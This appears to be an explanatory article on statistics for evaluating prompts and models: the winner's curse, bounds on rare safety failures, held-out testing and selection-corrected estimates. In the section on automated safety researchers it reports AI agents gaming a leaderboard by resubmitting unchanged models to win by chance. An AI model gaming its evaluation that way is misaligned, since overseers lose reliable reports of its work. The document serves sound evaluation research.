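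Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep adding new kinds of tasks to fill the gaps it discovers. These deliberate changes to the test are also a form of drift. Scores from March and June then come from different tests, so a race that stores its elites' results has to run those elites again.

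## Rare failures and unequal costs in safety evaluations

Even a scorer that never changes and that no candidate can game gives little information about rare failures. Suppose the engineer's 100 prompts are used to generate replies to customers, and 1% of the replies from each prompt reveal another customer's personal details. The engineer tests every prompt on 100 messages. If failures are independent, each prompt has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of producing no failures. About 37 of the prompts will therefore look safe, although all 100 are equally unsafe.

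### What a clean record rules out

A candidate with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent tests without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $p$ gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a clean record:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

With 100 messages and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is 2.95%. A common approximation is $3/n$, the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it, as regulators require, to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced.

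When a sample contains no failures, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{0\times1/n}=0$, as if the failure rate were known exactly. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a valid safety test needs a margin even when the sample shows no variation, because a candidate above the safety limit can also produce a sample with no failures.

The 2.95% bound applies to a prompt the engineer picked before seeing any results. If all 100 prompts failed 4% of the time, there would be an 82% chance that at least one had no failures in testing, and the engineer would report a bound of 3% for it. A Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates replaces $\alpha$ with 0.0005, which raises the bound to 7.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* points out that the formula has an advantage over the rule of three because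 it works at any significance level.

Lowering the corrected bound to 3% takes 250 clean messages per prompt, compared with 99 when testing a single prompt. Lowering it to 1% takes 757 instead of 299. Testing 100 prompts instead of one therefore multiplies the messages needed per prompt by only about 2.5.

The same arithmetic applies to an optimiser's edits. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a way to improve the instructions that language models follow when grading. The method requires evidence that an edit doesn't make the grader misjudge answers it previously graded correctly. In the paper's example, with a limit of 8% on these new errors, one round needs at least 73 answers even if the edit causes none.

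Test items that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that safety benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. With 25 items per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 100 items provide about as much evidence as 29 independent ones. Observing no failures would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

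### Too few failures to compare

A race also has to tell candidates apart. Suppose prompt A never fails and prompt B fails on 1% of messages. An exact paired test uses only the messages on which exactly one prompt fails. If the two prompts were equally safe, the same prompt would fail on all $d$ of these messages with probability $2\times(1/2)^d$, which is 6.25% for five messages and 3.1% for six. The test therefore needs at least six such messages to reach the 5% level.

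Six disagreements take 600 messages on average. With exactly 600, the chance of getting at least six is 55%, and raising it to 80% takes about 790 messages. Correcting for comparisons with 99 other prompts doubles the requirement to 12 disagreements, or about 1,200 messages.

Telling two nonzero failure rates apart is even harder. Kaur calculates that an unpaired test needs about 3,679 items per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance of detecting that difference is 23%.

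When failures are rare, the prompts tie on most messages, and ties contribute nothing to F-Race's test. Under irace's default rules, a race among these prompts could end after its second test, which comes after the sixth message. At that point, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 94% chance of having no failures.

Ranks don't reflect the severity of a failure, just as they don't reflect the size of a win. If prompt C is rude to 2% of customers, prompt D reveals bank details to 1%, and the scorer marks both as failures, D ranks first. Averaging severity scores fixes this only if the sample contains the severe failures. Suppose a leak is scored as 1,000 times as bad as a wrong answer and happens in one reply in 1,000. Leaks then add more to the average than all the wrong answers combined, but about 90% of 100-reply samples contain no leaks.

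### Treating candidates as unsafe until tested

F-Race treats candidates as equally good until there is evidence against one, so bad candidates stay in the race by default. Its tests are meant to limit how often it discards good candidates. When failures are rare, the tests have low statistical power and remove fewer bad candidates.

That is often acceptable when the goal is average accuracy, but accepting an unsafe prompt can do far more harm than rejecting a good one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that do safety research. People know when these systems find no solution, but unnoticed errors in their work will make people wrongly confident that the next system is safe.

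Kaur shows how to turn unequal costs into a sample size. Suppose deploying an unsafe model costs $L$ times as much as an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is worthwhile only if the test multiplies those odds by $1/(LO_0)$ or less. If $p_u$ is the failure rate of an unsafe model and $p_s$ that of a safe one, $n$ tests without a failure multiply the odds by

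$$\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

If a candidate's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 100 messages without a failure multiply the odds that it has the higher rate by only 0.60. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, they have to be multiplied by 0.01 to justify deployment, which takes 915 messages without a failure. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097.

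Another approach, learn-then-test, reverses the null hypothesis by assuming that each candidate's failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. It certifies a candidate only when the data reject that assumption. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains the method in detail. If the family-wise error rate is kept at or below 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every certified candidate meets the limit. The engineer can then pick the most accurate certified prompt without weakening this guarantee, although that prompt's accuracy score may still be inflated.

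With 100 candidates and a 3% limit, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,223 messages without a failure to certify a prompt, while an exact binomial test needs 250. But with 250 messages, a single failure disqualifies a prompt, so a prompt that fails 1% of the time, well within the limit, would pass the exact test only 8% of the time. With 1,000 messages, the exact test allows up to 13 failures, and the same prompt would pass 87% of the time.

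Farzaneh and Simeone also describe sequential versions, which use bets like those in Li's monitor for changed judges. The engineer could give each prompt a stake of 1, multiply it by $1/0.97$ after each safe reply and set it to zero at the first failure. If the true failure rate is 3% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 2,000 is at most 1 in 2,000, which is 5% divided among 100 prompts. A prompt's stake passes 2,000 after 250 safe replies in a row. The procedure is a race because the engineer drops each prompt at its first failure. A prompt that fails 5% of the time would last 20 messages on average. Smaller bets would let a prompt survive a failure but need more messages.

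The guarantee requires data that played no part in generating the candidates. Even when it holds, more than 5% of the certificates issued can be false. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the procedure issues a certificate at most 5% of the time, but every certificate it issues is false. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a study of control policies learned from recorded data, therefore reports both the overall rate of false certification and the share of certified policies that exceed the limit.

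### Thresholds and combined scores

Combining safety and accuracy into one average score lets higher accuracy make up for safety failures. Suppose prompt A is 80% accurate and has a safety failure 1% of the time, while prompt B is 85% accurate and has one 4% of the time. If the score is accuracy minus the failure rate, B wins by 81 to 79, but if each failure counts ten times, A wins by 70 to 45.

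A larger weight also magnifies noise. On 100 messages, the standard error of a 1% failure rate is about 1 percentage point. A weight of ten raises this to about 10 points, which is more than the 4-point standard error of the accuracy score. A search that maximises the combined score will then mostly pick prompts that happened not to fail during the test.

A separate safety threshold prevents this trade, but comparing the measured failure rate with the threshold isn't enough. A prompt that truly fails 4% of the time has a 43% chance of failing no more than three times in 100 messages. If the engineer requires the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, corrected for 100 candidates, to be below 3%, no prompt can pass on 100 messages. This at least shows that the test is too small.

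### Which way the winner's curse points

Choosing the safest-looking candidate understates risk, while choosing the prompt that best brings out a dangerous capability can overstate that capability. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true rate of 10%, and an evaluator tries each on 50 tasks with independent results. An evaluator measuring success at a dangerous task would pick the highest observed rate, which averages about 22%, while one measuring unsafe replies would pick the lowest, which averages about 1.3%.

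Evaluators deliberately look for the highest score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes trying to match the performance that a motivated attacker could reach with comparable effort. It cites a case in which giving models tools and letting them reason step by step improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. An evaluator who tries too few methods can therefore underestimate the danger, even though luck inflates the best score found. Running the winning prompt on new tasks removes that inflation but doesn't reveal better prompts that nobody tried.

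An auditor who tries 1,000 scenarios and reports the one with the most failures will probably overstate how often the model fails in that scenario. According to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), earlier work on adaptive searches of this kind had not systematically assessed how reliable their findings were. A failure that the auditor can reproduce still shows that the model can fail in that way, however many scenarios the auditor tried.

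### Automated researchers that look for safety fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that make small open models safer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten problems, including deception and prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing a leaderboard and building on each other's methods.

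The agents proposed 1,601 methods, about 150 per problem. A method's score was the geometric mean, across a problem's three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where some of the work took place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upward.

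Chen and colleagues also tested methods on a held-out benchmark for each problem, which the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. For further tests, they chose the leading method with the best held-out score. That made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, so they used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations, as the independent test. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length. This is good evidence that the improvements are real, but it doesn't measure the inflation in the leaderboard scores, because Petri uses different scenarios and a different scale.

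For two problems, they also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought little or no further improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit, or that progress continued too slowly to detect. Luck in the leaderboard scores could have contributed too.

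A monitor flagged 39 of the methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to get a higher score by chance, which exploits the winner's curse. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard.

One team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The team closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark, and the gap on a third widened by 12%. Testing on more items from the first benchmark would have confirmed the 71% without revealing the poor results on the other two.

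The study rejected a method for harming general ability only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of three capability benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's. Drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could therefore pass. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop passed the check, but a drop on all ten problems is hard to attribute to chance, even though the problems shared test items and some models.

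In a later run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents worked on ten problems at once, and a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. Selecting on the average of the ten safety measures alone would have favored the highest-scoring submission, at 48.0, but it failed this check, as did every other submission that beat the eventual winner's 21.6. The winning method also made the model refuse slightly more than the limit allowed, and passed only because its confidence interval extended down to the limit.

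All the benchmarks in the main study measured common failures. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90%. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare for any benchmark to measure.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Most safety tests record one answer per request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of requests. Rare failures take far more sampling to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When they always took the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%. For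 Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

These counts require a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through false alarms alone, though the result for Olmo suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and gave similar estimates.

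The method can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the few it does produce get enormous weights, which can make the estimate useless. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on partial answers that seem likely to become failures.

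In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because underestimates give developers false confidence. Their method underestimated worst-case misuse risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

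Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) directly address comparing two models in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained a model to write safer code for checking secret passwords. A sample of 2,000 answers from either the original or the trained model typically contained no failures, and showing that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand answers. Their method reverses the change that training made and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. It then measures how quickly the failure rate changes and extrapolates back to the trained model. The method requires access to both models' word-by-word probabilities.

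With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to choose between two models when one fails half as often as the other. The winner's curse also applies to these estimates. If 100 models had the same true failure rate, and the errors were independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the lowest estimate would typically be about a fifth of the true rate.

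## Ways to measure the winner after selection

Luck on one set of items doesn't carry over to items that played no part in the search. The simplest way to measure a winner is therefore to race the candidates on one set, fix the choice, and score the winner once on a held-out set. Other methods use the same data more efficiently, but they need stronger assumptions or estimate a slightly different quantity.

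### A single held-out test

The frozen winner's average on $n$ held-out messages is unbiased, and its standard error is the one for a single prompt chosen in advance. At 70% accuracy, a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points requires

$$n=0.7\times0.3\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2\approx 900$$

messages. An interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 320, and plus or minus 1 point takes about 8,070. Running one prompt on 900 messages is cheap next to a race with 5,000 evaluations. The larger cost is usually that someone has to label 900 messages and keep them away from the optimiser.

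Comparing the winner with the prompt already in use takes fewer messages. If the difference between the two has a variance of 0.1 per item, as in earlier examples, testing both prompts on the same 900 messages measures the gain to within about 2 points.

The engineer can't use held-out messages to choose the winner. Suppose the engineer has only 400 labelled messages and 100 prompts whose true performance varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing on 200 messages instead of all 400 gives a winner that is on average 0.4 points worse. Measuring that winner on the other 200 gives a typical error of 3.2 points. Choosing on all 400 and reporting the winner's score on them would overstate its performance by about 1 point on average, but the typical error would be only 2.5 points.

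A biased score can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased one, but only if the prompts were fixed before scoring. In Hu and Tang's loops, which rewrote prompts over many generations, reusing 16 items produced a bias of over 13 points, which is too large for any reduction in messages to justify.

irace's testing option meets this standard by default, provided that the test instances differ from the tuning instances. Its post-selection race doesn't, because it is part of the selection.

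A user can still spoil the test. In a sample log in the guide by Lopez-Ibanez and colleagues, irace tests 16 configurations on 10 instances, and a separate command lets the user repeat the testing at any later time. If the user picks the best of the 16 by their test results, the test instances become another selection set.

### Consulting the held-out set repeatedly

Suppose the engineer runs 20 searches, scores each winner on the same 900 held-out messages and reports the highest score. If the 20 winners are equally good, that score is on average 1.4 points too high.

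Feedback from a held-out set can do much more damage if someone exploits it. Imagine a competition with 900 yes-or-no items that returns the exact score of every submission. A cheat submits 300 lists of random answers, flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each item. Each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the majority vote combines it. The final list therefore scores about 68% on average, although the same method would get only 50% on new items.

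Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed the reusable holdout to limit this leakage. The engineer can study the selection set freely but sees the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each new prompt, the program compares the prompt's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, which varies slightly at random, it returns the selection score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times.

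Suppose the threshold is about 4 points. If a prompt scores 75% on the selection set and 73% on the held-out set, the engineer receives the answer 75% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a prompt scores 83% and 74%, the engineer receives an answer near 74%, a sign that the prompt is overfitted to the selection set.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one held-out message would barely change the probability of any set of answers. Anything the engineer computes from private answers is also private, including the next prompt to try. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses this property to prove that the answers stay accurate however the engineer chooses each question. The number of held-out items needed grows slowly with the number of questions but faster with the number of times the two scores disagree.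 An optimiser that overfits in every generation would soon reach the number of disagreements its held-out set can support.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the best score shown so far by at least a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. The rule guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate. Because the guarantee is this narrow, an earlier proof that seemed to rule out such methods does not apply. The rule also worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle contest.

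The earlier limit on average inflation, $\sqrt{\ln m/(2n)}$, shows why less feedback helps. Here $m$ counts the prompts that the search could have reached, and it shrinks when the leaderboard has fewer possible messages to send. With 80 submissions and 900 items, the limit is 55 points if the engineer sees every exact score. It is 15 points with a Ladder that starts at 70% and moves in steps of 2 points, and 4.9 points for 80 prompts written in advance. These are worst cases, and real searches should fall far below the first two. Blum and Hardt's own analysis uses the same kind of argument. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), it depends on how long a description of the leaderboard's replies has to be.

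The Ladder is vulnerable when one person holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of items roughly proportional to $M/\varepsilon^3$, where $M$ is the number of accounts. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many items. An engineer who runs five searches against one held-out set, with a separate Ladder for each, is like someone with five accounts.

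### Choosing and measuring on one pool

Cross-fitting uses every item for both selection and scoring. The engineer picks a winner on one half of the items and scores it on the other half, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two held-out scores. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, this worked best for removing inflation when the candidates were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart. They also warn that correcting for bias usually increases variance. The added variance may leave an engineer unable to tell whether a new prompt beats the current one.

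The two halves may also pick different winners, in which case cross-fitting measures how well prompts chosen this way perform on average, rather than how well one particular prompt performs.

SIREN, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, extends this idea. It works as follows:

1. The search ends, and the engineer freezes a shortlist of $K$ candidates.
2. Every candidate on the shortlist runs on a pool of items that the search never used.
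3. SIREN splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. It gives each candidate a weight based on its scoring-half result, then takes the weighted average of the held-out results.
5. It repeats the last two steps, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the answers.

If $S_k$ is candidate $k$'s score on the scoring half, between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$q_k=\frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}e^{S_\ell/\tau}}.$$

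The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers. SIREN uses weights instead of picking a single winner because, when two candidates are close, a few items can change which one wins and make the result jump. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 95% intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when two candidates were nearly tied. With weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

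SIREN computes the interval with an item-level bootstrap. It first calculates each item's combined contribution to the estimate through the held-out averages and the weights. It then subtracts the average contribution from each item's, multiplies each difference by a random draw from a normal distribution, and adds up the results. The spread of 2,000 such totals shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool, and the search doesn't have to run again.

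In simulations with equally good candidates and 500 items, the best score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. When one team tried 50 candidates and another tried three, comparing their best scores favoured the first team 94% of the time, although the candidates were equally good.

The results on real models need more careful interpretation because the weights in those experiments were nearly equal. With $\tau=1$, a prompt that scores 80% gets a weight of 0.55, and one that scores 60% gets 0.45. SIREN's estimate for this pair would be about 71%, which is the expected performance when one of the two prompts is drawn at random with those weights, but an engineer who deploys the better prompt wants to know its own score of 80%.

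Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 176 combinations of model, tuner, budget and MMLU-Pro subject. The winner's own score differed from the expected score of the weighted draw by 1.85 points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. When they compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the error was 0.22 points for the winner's own score and 0.24 for SIREN's estimate. Under this second comparison, both methods correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 165 cases.

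The apparent advantage and most of the changed conclusions about tuning therefore came from the choice of target. The winner's curse was small here because each shortlist had at most ten candidates and each pool had over 1,100 questions. SIREN would probably help more with smaller pools or longer shortlists.

SIREN's guarantee applies only to one completed search, not to what another search would find. In one check, SIREN estimated 35.0% after a single search, and the prompts returned by ten searches averaged 35.2% on other questions. The uncertainty was over 2 points either way, so this is weak evidence that the two agree in general. An engineer with a separate pool and a single frozen winner can just score that winner on the whole pool.

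### Shrinking the winner's score

Shrinkage needs no extra items. It moves each score towards the average score of all the candidates by an amount that depends on how much of the spread in scores is due to luck.

Suppose four prompts score 80%, 74%, 72% and 70% on the same 50 fresh messages. Their average is 74%, and the variance of the four scores is 18.7 squared points. If the difference between two prompts has a variance of 0.1 per item, luck specific to each prompt contributes $0.05/50$, or 10 squared points. That leaves 8.7 for true differences, so the share of the variance that comes from true differences is

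$$h^2=\frac{8.7}{18.7}\approx0.46.$$

The estimate for the winner is $74+0.46\times(80-74)$, or about 76.8%. The order of the prompts doesn't change.

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on candidates from one of their loops. With 16 items, the winners' measured advantages over the other rewrites were 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinkage brought the average to within 0.6 points of the held-out value. This is good evidence that the correction works on average, but a single run gives only a rough estimate of $h^2$, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 for 16 items.

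Shrinkage doesn't remove luck that all the candidates share. If the 50 messages were easy, the average of 74% is too high, and so is the corrected score. The corrected score is also too high if the engineer shrinks towards the average of a race's survivors, because the survivors tend to have been lucky. The method assumes that true performance follows a bell curve, so it would overcorrect the score of one exceptional prompt among many ordinary ones. It also can't undo inflation from reusing items over many generations, because the reuse has raised the scores of the incumbent and its descendants together.

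### Intervals for the winner

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed methods for computing a confidence interval for a winner's true performance without new data. Their conditional method accounts for the winner having been chosen because its score was the highest.

Suppose the top prompt scores 80% and the runner-up scores 70%, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 6.5 points for each score. The top prompt would have won with any score above 70%. If its true performance were 79.4%, half of its winning scores would be above 80% and half below, so 79.4% is a sensible estimate. The correction is only 0.6 points because the lead is ten points.

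If the runner-up scores 78%, the same calculation gives 67%. One would expect a lead of only 2 points if the winner's true performance were well below both scores and it had cleared 78% by luck. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 91%, so the engineer learns almost nothing from it.

The hybrid method prevents such extreme intervals. It first constructs a wide interval for each candidate, so that with very high probability the intervals all contain their candidates' true performance. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that when they do, every score is reasonably close to its true value, so the conditional calculation can ignore the extreme possibilities. With 100 prompts and a tenth of the 5% error allowance used for this first step, the interval in the example can't extend below about 54%.

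The hybrid method requires roughly normal errors and a good estimate of how they vary together, according to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). Its intervals also stay slightly too wide when one candidate is clearly ahead, because the first step uses part of the error allowance. Berman and colleagues found the intervals too conservative in their simulations.

*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid method gives up conditional coverage. Over repeated selections, 95% of its intervals contain the winner's true performance, but the rate may be lower when a particular prompt wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that someone who asks about drug A because it won a trial needs conditional coverage. An engineer who always deploys the winner, whichever prompt that is, can often accept coverage that holds only on average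 across selections.

Both intervals need modification before they can be used for a race. The calculation above assumes that every candidate ran on a fixed number of items and that the highest score won. The winner of a race also had to survive each elimination test, so its score depends on luck in a more complicated way. The candidates must also have been fixed in advance, so the intervals don't apply to scores that guided an optimiser's search.

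### Claims about which candidate is best

An accurate score for the winner doesn't show that it is the best candidate. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In repeated samples of questions, the model in first place was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task.

Multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) returns a set of candidates that contains the best one with at least 95% probability. Separate 95% intervals for each candidate don't provide this guarantee, because whether a candidate is best depends on how all the others perform. A paired bootstrap resamples the items with replacement, recalculates every candidate's score on the same resampled items, and measures how much the differences between candidates vary by chance. MCB then keeps every candidate whose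 distance from the leader could plausibly be due to chance.

If 100 prompts run on the same 50 messages with the usual variance of 0.1, MCB keeps every prompt within about 14 points of the leader. The uncorrected pairwise test in an earlier example dropped prompts that trailed by about 9 points. With 800 messages, MCB's margin falls to 3.4 points. In the leaderboard data, the 95% sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

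Even if the leader is rarely the best model, regret may be tiny when 35 models are almost tied, so these figures don't show that users of the leaderboard lose much. MCB is useful when someone wants to claim first place, or when the engineer wants the cheapest prompt among those that might be best. After a race, the MCB set is valid only if the earlier eliminations also controlled the risk of dropping the best candidate, because the bootstrap can't bring back a prompt the race has dropped.

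### Testing until there is enough evidence

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often the engineer checks the results. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) uses one to decide whether a new prompt should replace the current one.

The test runs the current prompt and the new one on the same items and ignores items on which they tie. Like Li's monitor for changed judges, it is a series of bets with a starting stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new prompt is right and by 0.5 when only the current one is right. The new prompt replaces the current one once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if there are losses among them.

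If the two prompts are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average multiplier is $(1.5+0.5)/2=1$. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and the same limit holds if the new prompt is worse.

Optional stopping is safe here under these conditions:

- The engineer fixes the new prompt before seeing its results on any of the test items.
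- The items arrive in random order from the distribution of interest. If the new prompt is no better, each disagreement must then have at most an even chance of going its way, whatever happened before.
- The engineer sets the size of each bet before seeing the next result.

Picking the best of several rewrites and then testing it on the same items breaks the first condition, and so does reusing the items over generations. Hu and Tang note that either practice voids the guarantee. Even with fresh items, the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so if the engineer tests 80 useless rewrites, the test may accept up to four of them on average. Dividing the limit by 80 to correct for this raises the required stake from 20 to 1,600. A rewrite that wins 70% of disagreements would then need about 97 disagreements instead of 39.

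The bet size also limits what the test can detect. Shawn explains that small gains need more items, but with these multipliers the test would usually miss some gains no matter how many items it used. The stake tends to shrink unless the new prompt wins more than 63% of disagreements, which is a gain of about 2.6 points if the prompts disagree on 10% of messages. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, a rewrite that wins 60% of disagreements would pass after about 150 of them, or 1,500 messages.

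In Shawn's loops, PACE accepted very few useless changes, but so did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items. PACE's practical advantage is that it can stop early. Stopping early also inflates the measured gain, so the engineer needs to measure the new prompt's improvement on items that the test didn't use.

### What each method offers

| Method | What it tells the engineer | Main assumptions | Cost |
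|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out test | The frozen winner's true performance | Held-out items are independent of the search | About 900 labelled items for ±3 points |
| Reusable holdout | Whether selection scores can be trusted during a search | Access only through noisy answers | Many items; a limited allowance |
| Ladder | The best score so far | Feedback only for clear improvements | Many items; hides small gains |
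| SIREN | Expected score of a weighted draw from a shortlist | Search finished; separate pool | Every shortlisted candidate runs on the pool |
| Shrinkage | A corrected estimate for the winner | Fresh items; bell-shaped true performance | No extra items |
| Hybrid intervals | A range for the winner's true performance | Fixed candidates; roughly normal errors | No extra items; wide when scores are close |
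| MCB | A set that probably contains the best candidate | Fixed candidates; independent items | Often a large set |
| PACE | Whether one new candidate is better | Fixed candidate; fresh items | May miss small gains |

### A worked protocol

Suppose the engineer has 1,400 labelled messages and a current prompt that is correct about 70% of the time. The engineer can use a race to find a replacement and a single held-out test to measure its accuracy.

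1. **Set the test aside.** Before anyone writes a prompt, the engineer draws 900 of the 1,400 messages at random and stores them where neither the optimiser nor the model that writes prompts can read them.
2. **Race on the rest.** The optimiser generates and races prompts on the other 500 messages. The engineer can use irace's uncorrected tests, since the aim here is a good choice and the final score won't depend on their error rate.
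3. **Freeze the choice.** The race ends with a winner that scored 80% on the messages used to choose it. The engineer records the exact prompt, the model version and the scorer, and decides in advance to deploy the winner only if the 95% interval for its gain lies above zero.
4. **Test once.** The winner and the current prompt each run on all 900 held-out messages, which takes 1,800 evaluations. Suppose the winner gets 74% right and the current prompt 70%. With a variance of 0.1 per item, the 95% interval for the gain is 1.9 to 6.1 points, so the engineer deploys the winner.
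5. **Report the held-out result.** The winner's accuracy is 74%, give or take 2.9 points. The engineer also reports the 80%, which puts the inflation at about 6 points, and the number of prompts tried. People should check a sample of the replies if the scorer might be open to gaming, and rare failures need a separate and much larger test.
6. **Retire the test.** If the winner had failed, trying the runner-up on the same 900 messages would have started a new selection. The engineer instead adds those messages to the selection set for the next race and labels new ones for the next test.

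PACE could shorten the fourth step if the engineer only needs to decide whether to deploy the winner. If the two prompts disagree on 10% of messages and the winner is right in 70% of those cases, a gain of 4 points, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 400 messages. The engineer could then deploy the winner and run both prompts on the remaining 500 messages to measure the gain.
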